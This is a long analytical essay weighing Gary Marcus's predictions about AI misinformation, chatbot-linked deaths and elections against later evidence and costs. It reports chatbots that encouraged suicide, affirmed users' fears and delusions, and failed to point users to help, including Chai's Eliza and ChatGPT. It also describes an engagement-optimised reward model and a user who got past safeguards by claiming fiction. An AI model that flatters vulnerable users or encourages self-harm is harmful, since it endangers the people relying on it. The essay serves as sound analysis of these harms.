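# Gary Marcus's "AI's Jurassic Park Moment" and his predictions about chatbots, misinformation and a first death

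## What Marcus predicted in December 2022, and his reasons

In his December 2022 essay *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, about ChatGPT and similar programs, Gary Marcus warned that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and the co-author, with Ernest Davis, of *Rebooting AI*. That same month, WIRED also published a shorter piece in which he predicted that 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that outsiders would use such systems to affect elections. These forecasts differ a good deal in precision, so some are easier than others to check against events.

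OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free website where anyone could type a request and get a fluent reply. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and image makers such as Dall-E 2 are examples of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request.

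The Markup (2023), a technology news outlet, made a rough but useful comparison between the method and the way Google completes a half-typed search from what thousands of people typed before. At each step the model rates possible next fragments by how likely they are, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT did not look anything up as it wrote, and it could produce a false sentence that resembled many true ones as easily as it could produce a true one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In Marcus's example, someone asks why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. An explanation usually follows a question of that form, so the model writes that porcelain helps "to balance the nutritional content of the milk".

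### The argument of the essay

Marcus bases his warning on what he calls three facts. LLMs are unreliable in both reasoning and fact. People can easily automate them to produce misinformation (false or misleading content, whatever the intent) on an unprecedented scale. They also cost almost nothing to run, so the price of disinformation (misinformation spread to deceive) is falling toward zero.

His first piece of evidence was Galactica, a language model that Meta had released in mid-November 2022. Several AI researchers, including Marcus, objected that its output could not be trusted. Reports spread that it could write political and scientific misinformation, and Meta withdrew it after three days. The withdrawal did not reassure Marcus, because Meta had initially made the model open-source and had published a paper on its methods, so anyone with the skills could reproduce it. Stability AI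 was already considering its own version. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was producing essays on adding wood chips to breakfast cereal, and one user had got it to praise nuclear war.

Marcus thought the first wave of misinformation had already reached Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that programmers rely on. Users had posted so many ChatGPT answers, many of them wrong, that the site temporarily banned them. Marcus called the issue existential. If worthless code flooded the site, he argued, programmers would leave, its database of over 30 million questions and answers would become untrustworthy, and the site would die.

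The Meta and Stack Overflow cases support Marcus's claim that language models are unreliable better than they support his prediction of a tidal wave of misinformation. Meta had not set out to deceive anyone, and Marcus grants that most programmers are not malicious. Stack Overflow's trouble does suggest that a site can fill up with bad answers without anyone planning it, once answers take no effort to write. But Marcus needed a further argument to predict propaganda, and he took it from a study of Russia.

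Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a report for the research organisation RAND, wrote that since the 2008 incursion into Georgia, Russian propaganda had become rapid and high in volume, spread through many channels, and showed no regard for the truth. Marcus thinks its purpose is to leave people not knowing what to trust. Propagandists can achieve this by spreading two incompatible accounts of one event, which would damage a newspaper that did the same. Marcus therefore argues that, for propagandists, the hallucinations of a language model are "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He expected states to attack social media and set up fake websites at a volume never seen before, and scammers to follow with rings of fake sites that earn money from advertising.

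This step is ingenious, but it makes the first premise largely unnecessary. If propagandists do not need accuracy, a perfectly reliable model would be at least as useful to them, since it could write a better false article on request. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, drew attention to this gain in quality. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort by a state or group to shift opinion in a target population, and investigators have often recognised one by its copied text or clumsy, foreign-sounding idioms. Language models produce few of these signs. On this view, the danger would remain even if engineers eliminated hallucination.

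Propagandists were also posting on a large scale before language models could write for them. Musser estimated from files Twitter released on accounts it had removed that operators linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted some 17 million inauthentic tweets by December 2021, and operators linked to Turkey 15 million. Some of these operators used simple automation. Musser also cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. The "unprecedented scale" Marcus predicted would therefore have to exceed an already large volume, and perhaps a shortage of text never limited these operations.

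Marcus thought it too late to stop the technology and proposed four remedies:

- Social media companies and search engines should extend Stack Overflow's ban to misleading machine-made content in general, and remove users who post it regularly.
- Countries may in time have to treat misinformation as they treat libel, and make it actionable where there is enough malice and enough volume. He conceded that this would not be popular.
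- Platforms should validate accounts much more strictly, using systems such as human-ID.org that keep bots out while letting people stay anonymous.
- Researchers should build a new kind of AI to fight misinformation, by joining LLMs to the databases, webs of knowledge and reasoning of classical AI, because LLMs alone have no mechanism for verifying truth.

The title comes from the film *Jurassic Park*, based on Michael Crichton's novel about cloned dinosaurs that break loose in a park. In the film, the scientist Ian Malcolm complains that the park's researchers were so preoccupied with whether they could clone dinosaurs that they "didn't stop to think if they should". Marcus thought executives at Meta and OpenAI were as enthusiastic about their tools as the park's proprietors were about theirs.

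The essay first appeared in his newsletter. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional computing society, reprinted it as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022), dated December 12. *Scientific American* ran it as *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, with a subtitle that was milder than the text. It read that such systems "could create an avalanche of misinformation".

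### What the text costs

Marcus supports the third premise with two figures. Russian troll farms, offices whose staff post under false names, spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 election. By late 2022, anyone could buy a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000, or about two weeks of that budget. But the $500,000 buys only a source of text, while a troll farm's budget pays for writers, managers and false accounts.

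Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated the cost of the text alone. Using job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, Musser put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of 44 cents a post. A post of 40 tokens (the text fragments AI companies charge by) cost about a quarter of a cent with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Musser allowed up to 2.4 cents for an operator who ran a model on private machines. With no human in the process, the cost of a post falls from 44 cents to around one cent.

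Most operators, Musser thought, would want a person to check the drafts. That arrangement is cheaper than writing by hand when

(*w*/*αL* + *c*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster the person can review a draft than write one, *c* the cost of generating a draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. Suppose a handwritten post costs 44 cents and reviewing is six times as fast, the middle of Musser's range. Each draft then costs about 7 cents to review and 1 cent to generate. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post comes to about 11 cents.

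Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. On average, using the model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If three-quarters of the drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Labour made up most of the remaining cost.

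Whether disinformation becomes almost free therefore depends on whether the firehose argument is right. An operator who cares what the posts say must still pay people to read them, and saves perhaps two thirds of the cost. An operator who wants only noise doesn't need those readers, and Musser accepts that full automation may already have suited a campaign meant to distract in 2023.

Marcus turned out to be too cautious about the price of a private model. Musser drew on research in which a team brought an existing open model up to roughly the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, for under $600. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would save money over that option only for an operator who needed more than about 410 million posts. Open models also make it harder for a company like OpenAI to prevent misuse. It can monitor its customers and close their accounts, but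 that would cost a propagandist who could switch to a slightly worse open model at most about $740,000 over ten million posts.

Prices have since dropped much further. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, costs 50 cents per million tokens of output. The investment firm Bond, citing OpenAI, equates a hundred tokens with about 75 words. At that rate, a thousand 500-word articles take about 667,000 tokens, and generating them with Luna costs 33 cents. The instructions add a few cents at most, though the total will be higher if the model reasons at length before it writes. OpenAI charges a hundred times as much for the output of GPT-6 Astra, its far stronger model.

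| Writer | Price per million tokens of output | 1,000 articles of 500 words | 10 million posts of 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff at 44 cents a post | n/a | n/a | $4.4 million |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $60 | $40 | $24,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, late 2026 | $50 | $33 | $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 | $0.50 | $0.33 | $200 |

Luna's predecessor cost $1.20 per million tokens of output as recently as July 30, 2026, according to OpenAI. Over the longer term, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Neither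 estimate measures the cost of propaganda, which doesn't require PhD-level science, and Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows for abilities that models have had for some time. The difference between the two rates hardly matters here, because a thousand articles cost only 33 cents.

So the third premise has held for text. But Musser notes that maintaining a large network of false accounts often costs more than producing its content. An operation must also find an audience, which critics of Marcus regard as the real obstacle. Of Marcus's four remedies, stricter checks on accounts bear most directly on the cost of maintaining them.

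### The death prediction

Marcus predicted a death in a separate piece, and the essay contains no similar prediction. He wrote the piece in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, for WIRED's list of predictions for 2023, which the magazine published that December. In it, he predicted that "2023 will bear witness to the first death publicly tied to a chatbot".

He imagined that the death might happen after a chatbot encouraged someone who then committed murder, or after it broke a user's heart so badly that the user committed suicide. In either case, he warned, causality would be hard to prove, and nobody would know for sure whether the chatbot's words had been decisive.

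His reasons overlap with those in the essay. Language models were better than any earlier technology at passing for human, and no laboratory knew how to make them behave reliably. They were also becoming cheaper and more common, with almost no regulation. In a partial precedent, GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide when the French company Nabla tested it for medical use.

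### Which predictions events can settle

The WIRED prediction specifies a year and requires only that a death be "publicly tied" to a chatbot, not that the chatbot be shown to have caused it. Years later, in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus recalled it as a forecast of the first "chatbot-related death", omitting "publicly tied". A credible news report of a relative's accusation would satisfy the original wording, and the Belgian suicide that newspapers reported in March 2023 is the obvious candidate.

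Marcus doesn't say when the tidal wave of misinformation will arrive or how to measure it. He also doesn't predict its effect on any particular election, and mentions the 2016 election only to compare prices. "Overrun" could refer to the share of new web pages that machines write, the number of fake news sites, the share of falsehood in what people actually read, or a general loss of trust. Because generating text costs so little, the share of machine-written pages could rise sharply while the share of falsehood in what people read barely changed.

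OpenAI had raised a similar concern in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, partly for fear that people would use it to write misleading news. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Musser still described the use of LLMs for disinformation as largely speculative until 2023, when networks of Twitter accounts gave themselves away by posting ChatGPT's stock refusals.

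That record counts against the warning, though less than it might seem. Musser recalls that analysts in the 2010s expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made audio, images or video of a person or event. For years deepfakes stayed a minor part of Russian operations, and AI images became common in disinformation only once simple text-to-image tools appeared. Musser suspects that propagandists respond more to ease of use than to capability. If so, Marcus had better grounds for alarm in December 2022 than others had in 2019, because people could use ChatGPT just by typing.

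In April 2023 Marcus wrote that misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably do society more harm than bad medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots, so he did not see the death prediction as the more serious of the two.

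## The Belgian suicide of 2023 and later deaths tied to chatbots

On March 28, 2023, the Belgian daily La Libre reported a death like the one Marcus had predicted for that year. It published an interview with a widow who blamed her husband's suicide on six weeks of conversation with a chatbot named Eliza. The article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), calls the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children.

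Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a health researcher. About two years before his death he began reading obsessively about climate change. He put his doctorate aside, withdrew from his family and became very religious. He eventually lost faith that people could stop global warming and placed his hopes in artificial intelligence. Claire had persuaded him to go to an emergency department about a year earlier, well before he found Eliza, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

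Claire read the conversations only after Pierre died, and she shared them with La Libre. According to the newspaper, Eliza's replies almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and seemed to deepen his fears. Over time they took on the tone of a possessive lover. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity, and none of the replies discouraged him. Claire was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he had seen occasionally thought so too.

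Eliza was the default character on Chai, an app on which people talk to invented personalities or create their own. Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, had adapted GPT-J, a free model that the research group EleutherAI developed as an alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. La Libre mistakenly wrote that the chatbot used ChatGPT's technology, and some headlines repeated the error. The Brussels Times corrected its version the next day. The case is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained not to present itself as having feelings.

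Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with the family and called the death "a serious precedent". He wanted the law to clarify who is responsible in such cases, and said no technology should let content publishers escape their responsibilities. He also set up a working group to propose changes to the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting.

For De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), journalists soon tested the app by creating a Chai character and posing as a depressed user. The replies were encouraging at first, then urged suicide, and no warning or helpline appeared. The newspaper sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai Research, who answered a few days later with a picture of a new message directing users to help. His co-founder William Beauchamp said in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that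 the team had "worked around the clock" on it after learning of the death. Despite this message, Vice's reporters could still get dangerous material about suicide by asking the app for it.

### How Chai trained its chatbots

In a paper that same month, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Chai's researchers described how they had tried to get people to talk for longer and come back more often (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They first trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Then they trained a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate how engaging a user would find a reply.

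The reward model learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations on the app. Hiring people to judge so many replies would have cost too much, so the team took its labels mainly from what users did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send more messages. In another, it counted if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. Once the reward model is running, GPT-J drafts several replies to each message, usually four, and the app sends the one with the highest score

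*R*(*r*) = *P*(engaging | *r*, conversation so far)

where *r* is the draft reply and *P* is the probability that the reward model assigns.

To measure the effect, the team gave some users the chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one. According to the paper's abstract, conversations grew up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users still active thirty days after their first conversation, rose by more than 30%. In the abstract, the team attributes the rise in retention to the longer conversations, but in the thirty-day test that produced the retention figure, conversations grew by only 16.8%.

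| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

None of these labels records how the user is doing. A frightened man who keeps writing back counts as a success, and agreeing with him is probably a good way to keep him writing. Such agreement would fit the replies La Libre read, although Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement or connect any version of the model with Pierre. Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, since Chai had done all the optimisation towards being "more emotional, fun and engaging".

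### Whether the death met the prediction

Marcus had predicted a death "publicly tied" to a chatbot, and La Libre's report, published within three months, fit that wording. No earlier death seems to have been publicly linked to one. In the closest precedents, no one was harmed. In 2021, for example, a character on Replika, a rival companion app, urged an Italian journalist to kill someone.

Marcus did not claim that the chatbot caused Pierre's death. In a Q&A he published in April 2023, he wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause, that such events usually have several causes, and that Pierre was clearly already vulnerable. He still considered the logs evidence against the chatbot, because any competent professional would have recognised the danger and urged immediate care. He also expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands".

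One death among a large number of users is very weak evidence of an effect. Beauchamp put Chai's users at 5 million. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, and at that rate

5,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 450

of Chai's users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no influence on anyone. The American rate of about 14 per 100,000 gives 700. These figures are rough. Many of the 5 million may have opened the app once and left, and its users may be younger than average, which would lower the expected number, or lonelier, which would raise it. But if only a tenth of them used Chai regularly, the lower rate would still give 45 deaths a year.

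It was therefore very likely that someone who used a companion chatbot heavily would die by suicide in 2023, whether or not chatbots do any harm. For the prediction to come true, a relative also had to find the logs and speak to a journalist. Marcus correctly predicted that such a death would be reported, which is a lesser achievement than predicting a danger.

A real effect could also go unnoticed in these numbers. If Chai raised its users' risk by a tenth, about 45 more of them would die each year. Nobody could detect that increase by counting deaths, because two reasonable estimates of the baseline differ by 250.

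Logs are more informative than counts because they can show whether a person was already thinking of suicide when the conversations began, and what the program wrote in reply. Pierre's logs show that the program failed to respond to an emergency, but they can't show what he would have done without it. The timing is also ambiguous. He died after six weeks of intense use, but his troubles began long before, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse.

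Comparison groups would deal with this problem, and Chai was already assigning new users to different versions of its chatbot and following them for thirty days. But deaths are too rare to compare in groups of 10,000 users, since at the world suicide rate each group would be expected to have 0.07 suicides in thirty days. Researchers would have to compare something more common, such as how often users write about wanting to die.

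Outsiders seldom have the data for such a study. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes how a team at MIT worked around this by having one language model play a distressed user and another reply. The team simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases. Such a simulation can show which conversations tend to go wrong, but not what real users go on to do.

A reader who shared Marcus's worries asked in the comments on his post what Eliza had done that Goethe had not done with *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the 1774 novel that supposedly set off a wave of suicides. People can't help responding to characters in books and films either, the reader argued. Marcus had already replied to a cruder version of this objection, that people have always killed themselves after reading things. He pointed to the scale on which people use chatbots and the intimacy they develop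 with them.

Intimacy distinguishes a chatbot from Goethe's novel better than scale does, since a novel can also reach millions. Goethe wrote the same text for everyone and could not know when a particular reader was in danger. Pierre told Eliza he was thinking of suicide, and Chai could have programmed the app to respond to such a message with a helpline, as it did after he died. Chatbot makers therefore have a duty that novelists don't, though this doesn't show that chatbots drive more people to suicide than novels do.

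### Later deaths

Later cases involved larger companies, and several involved children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming strongly attached to a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let her suit proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

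Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and was soon confiding in it. His parents allege that it gave him harmful information and discouraged him from talking to his mother. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents point out that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material, and argue that it chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

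OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was building a fictional character. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI had published *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about strengthening safeguards so that they "remain reliable in long conversations". The parents' account and OpenAI's could both be accurate, because a chatbot whose safeguards weaken during a conversation could recommend a helpline many times and still produce something dangerous later.

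Austin Gordon died at 40 in the autumn of 2025, and his mother sued OpenAI in January 2026. Marcus found his case particularly alarming because, according to the logs, Gordon "had tried to resist ChatGPT's alleged encouragement". If a court accepts that reading, Gordon's logs would be stronger evidence of influence than Pierre's, because ChatGPT would have been pressuring someone who was reluctant.

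A case resembling Marcus's other scenario, in which a chatbot encourages someone who then commits murder, came later. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT's replies had affirmed his suspicions. The case matches the scenario only loosely, because the families' lawyers accuse the chatbot of feeding a delusion, not of proposing a killing.

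By late 2026, public reports had connected a few dozen deaths with chatbots, including deaths from shootings and overdoses in which someone had used the chatbot largely for information. This is far fewer than the "hundreds or thousands" Marcus thought possible, though a case usually becomes public only when a family or the police examine the logs.

### The lawsuits

Most of the litigation concerns OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had brought together 13 cases, including those over Raine and Soelberg, so that shared evidence and legal questions could be handled at once. The coordinated cases were still at an early stage that summer. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs'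 lead lawyers in August. Soelberg's estate has a separate suit in federal court, which OpenAI failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

OpenAI has a stronger legal position where a user harmed strangers. A gunman who had consulted ChatGPT killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one of them sued. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's request for dismissal, which argues that OpenAI could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

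*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after a similar one from Florida in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite cases in which the chatbot encouraged suicide and delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also treat its flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, an accusation that Chai's paper would have made easy to bring against Chai. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but they filed separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims.

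A charge about safety claims may be easier to prove than a wrongful death, because it depends less on the cause of any one person's death. Families continue to bring wrongful-death cases. That same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

### How many users are at risk, and whether chatbots help

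OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number at 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate is uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a detector for something so rare also flags harmless conversations. If it wrongly flagged just 5 users in 10,000, those mistakes would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The figure also doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT, since people may already be in despair when they turn to it. At the world suicide rate, about 1,400 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide every week even without chatbots. The few dozen deaths in press reports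 and lawsuits are therefore almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number.

With so many people at risk, small changes in the model's replies could do a lot of good or harm. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, its main model in late 2025, had reduced replies that broke the company's guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. In deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% before the update. The clinicians who helped judge the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and the company did not report what happened to the users.

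404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* discusses a Stanford survey in which several people credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts. The article criticizes the researchers for passing over years of reports that users blamed the same app for mental crises. Surveys like this are also biased, however carefully they are worded, because users who died by suicide cannot answer them.

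## The Senate testimony of May 2023 and how the elections went

On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a statement in what sounded like his own voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and a voice-cloning program trained on his speeches had produced the audio.

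According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Marcus told the senators that the new systems would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" and that outsiders would "use them to affect our elections". He made a separate claim that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions", perhaps more than social media do. The election claim concerns people who use AI to deceive voters, but a chatbot could change its users' views without anyone having planned it.

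Marcus also submitted a written statement, which included a fake news story he had got GPT-4 to write. He left the story out of his spoken remarks. It is good evidence that the model would write false news on request, but it doesn't show whether anyone would read or believe it.

The election claim is loosely worded, since "affect" could mean that foreign operators would try to influence voters or that they would change who won. Marcus did not name a particular election in his opening statement, and Altman brought up the coming one.

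Altman did so in answer to Senator Josh Hawley. Hawley had been reading a study that used language models, adapted to the media a group of people consumed, to predict how that group would answer opinion surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern", especially with an election the next year and the models improving. He also expected people to adapt, as they had when Photoshop appeared.

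Marcus thought the risk was worse than Hawley had described, because the systems might manipulate people directly, "maybe not even intentionally". He cited a Wall Street Journal article, "Help! My Political Beliefs Were Altered by a Chatbot!", and an experiment, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed users' views. Since a model's biases depend on its training data, he wanted OpenAI to disclose what it had trained GPT-4 on.

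When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific rules, Marcus asked for a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency that could recall systems after release, and money for research into more trustworthy AI. Four weeks later, in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), he also proposed licences and watermarks for generative AI, so that investigators could trace harm to its source. Companies would be liable if people used their tools for the "widespread, automatized production of harmful misinformation".

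In December 2022 Marcus had mainly asked the platforms that carry misinformation to act, but in his Senate testimony he placed most of the responsibility on the companies that build the models. Licences and watermarks would not stop a propagandist who runs an open model on private machines, and they do not limit how far a false story spreads.

### The elections of 2024

The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a robocall that used a copy of President Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in New Hampshire's presidential primary. Up to 20,000 voters received it, according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of the Future of Free Speech. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million. Nobody knows how many people, if any, the call kept from voting.

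The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) that the call used a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read typed messages to voters.

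For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or an actor. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. This is a strong point about any single fake but a weaker one about Marcus's warning, which was about volume. At $300 each, ten thousand handmade fakes would cost $3 million. The estimates count against his warning only if propagandists had no use for that many fakes.

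People spreading election misinformation seem to have mostly used older methods. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election, found cheap fakes, meaning misleading media made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a sentence by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

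Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected similar counts from several countries and platforms:

| What was counted | AI-made content |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | fewer than 24, about 1% |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during elections | less than 1% |
| 1,695 checks by one fact-checking organisation | 1.35% |
| Material that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
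| The News Literacy Project's US examples | about 6% |
| Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election | 16 cases |
| The same in the EU and French elections combined | 11 cases |

In September 2024 the US intelligence agencies reported that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but had not revolutionised them. This makes Marcus's claim true in its weaker sense, but there is no good case for the stronger sense. In Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier said that AI fakes did not seem to have been "determinative in any election that we're aware of".

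The most likely exception is Slovakia's parliamentary election of 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread widely in which the pro-European candidate seemed to be committing electoral fraud. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both the result and the recording's popularity. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the recording.

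### Production, reach and persuasion

Simon and Altay cite "AI's Jurassic Park moment" as a source of the view that AI will harm elections by increasing the quantity of misinformation. They argue that this would happen only if AI increased the production of false content more than reliable content, and if the false content then reached people and persuaded them. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

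Their reasoning is easier to follow as a product:

votes changed = *N* × *v* × *p*

where *N* is the number of false items, *v* the average number of times people see each one, and *p* the chance that seeing one changes a vote. Marcus had good evidence that *N* could grow at almost no cost. But people have limited time. If they give false political content *V* views in total, then *v* = *V*/*N*, and the product is simply *V* × *p*. Ten times as many false articles would get a tenth as many readers each. Extra production would matter only if it led people to view more misinformation overall, or made each item more convincing.

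Simon and Altay doubt that it would increase the total, because the internet already offers more misinformation than people want. Its main consumers are a small group who seek it out. People who dislike vaccines, for instance, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

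There is also good evidence that *p* is small for ordinary campaign messages. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections to be zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. A propagandist who could produce unlimited text for free would still have to persuade voters, which well-funded campaigns have largely failed to do.

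This argument applies better to votes than to trust, because a firehose of falsehood could damage trust without changing any votes. Simon and Altay reply that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, so falsehoods from strangers shouldn't confuse them much.

People can doubt real evidence even when nobody has made a fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim during the US campaign that genuine photographs of a crowd welcoming Harris were fabricated, although thousands of people had been there. Marcus had warned the senators that invented evidence would make it easier for "anybody" to "deny anything". According to Simon and Altay, no systematic research has yet shown that such denials change the course of major political stories.

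### What the counts could miss

A database of known cases contains only what somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that theirs may be missing many entries, though they add that a list the German Marshall Fund began collecting in September 2023 has only 133. Both lists probably miss fluent AI-written text, such as a comment under a news story, because it doesn't attract attention the way a president's cloned voice does. The counts are therefore most reliable for sound and video and least reliable for text, which was Marcus's main concern in 2022. The Indian study did include private messages, but the sample in the table covers only those that went viral.

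Small effects are also hard to detect. Simon and Altay reasonably argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse, the effect would have appeared as a gap between polls and results. But polls often miss by more than a point for ordinary reasons. Even a controlled experiment would need to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point in an evenly divided electorate, researchers would need about

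4 / 0.005² = 160,000

voters in each of two groups. They would also have to control who saw the propaganda, which is impossible with a covert foreign campaign. Half a point can decide a close race. The evidence from 2024 makes it very unlikely that AI moved large numbers of votes, but a small push in a close contest could have escaped everyone's notice. Simon and Altay accept this, and say that firm conclusions would need much better data.

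### Whether chatbots can change voters' minds

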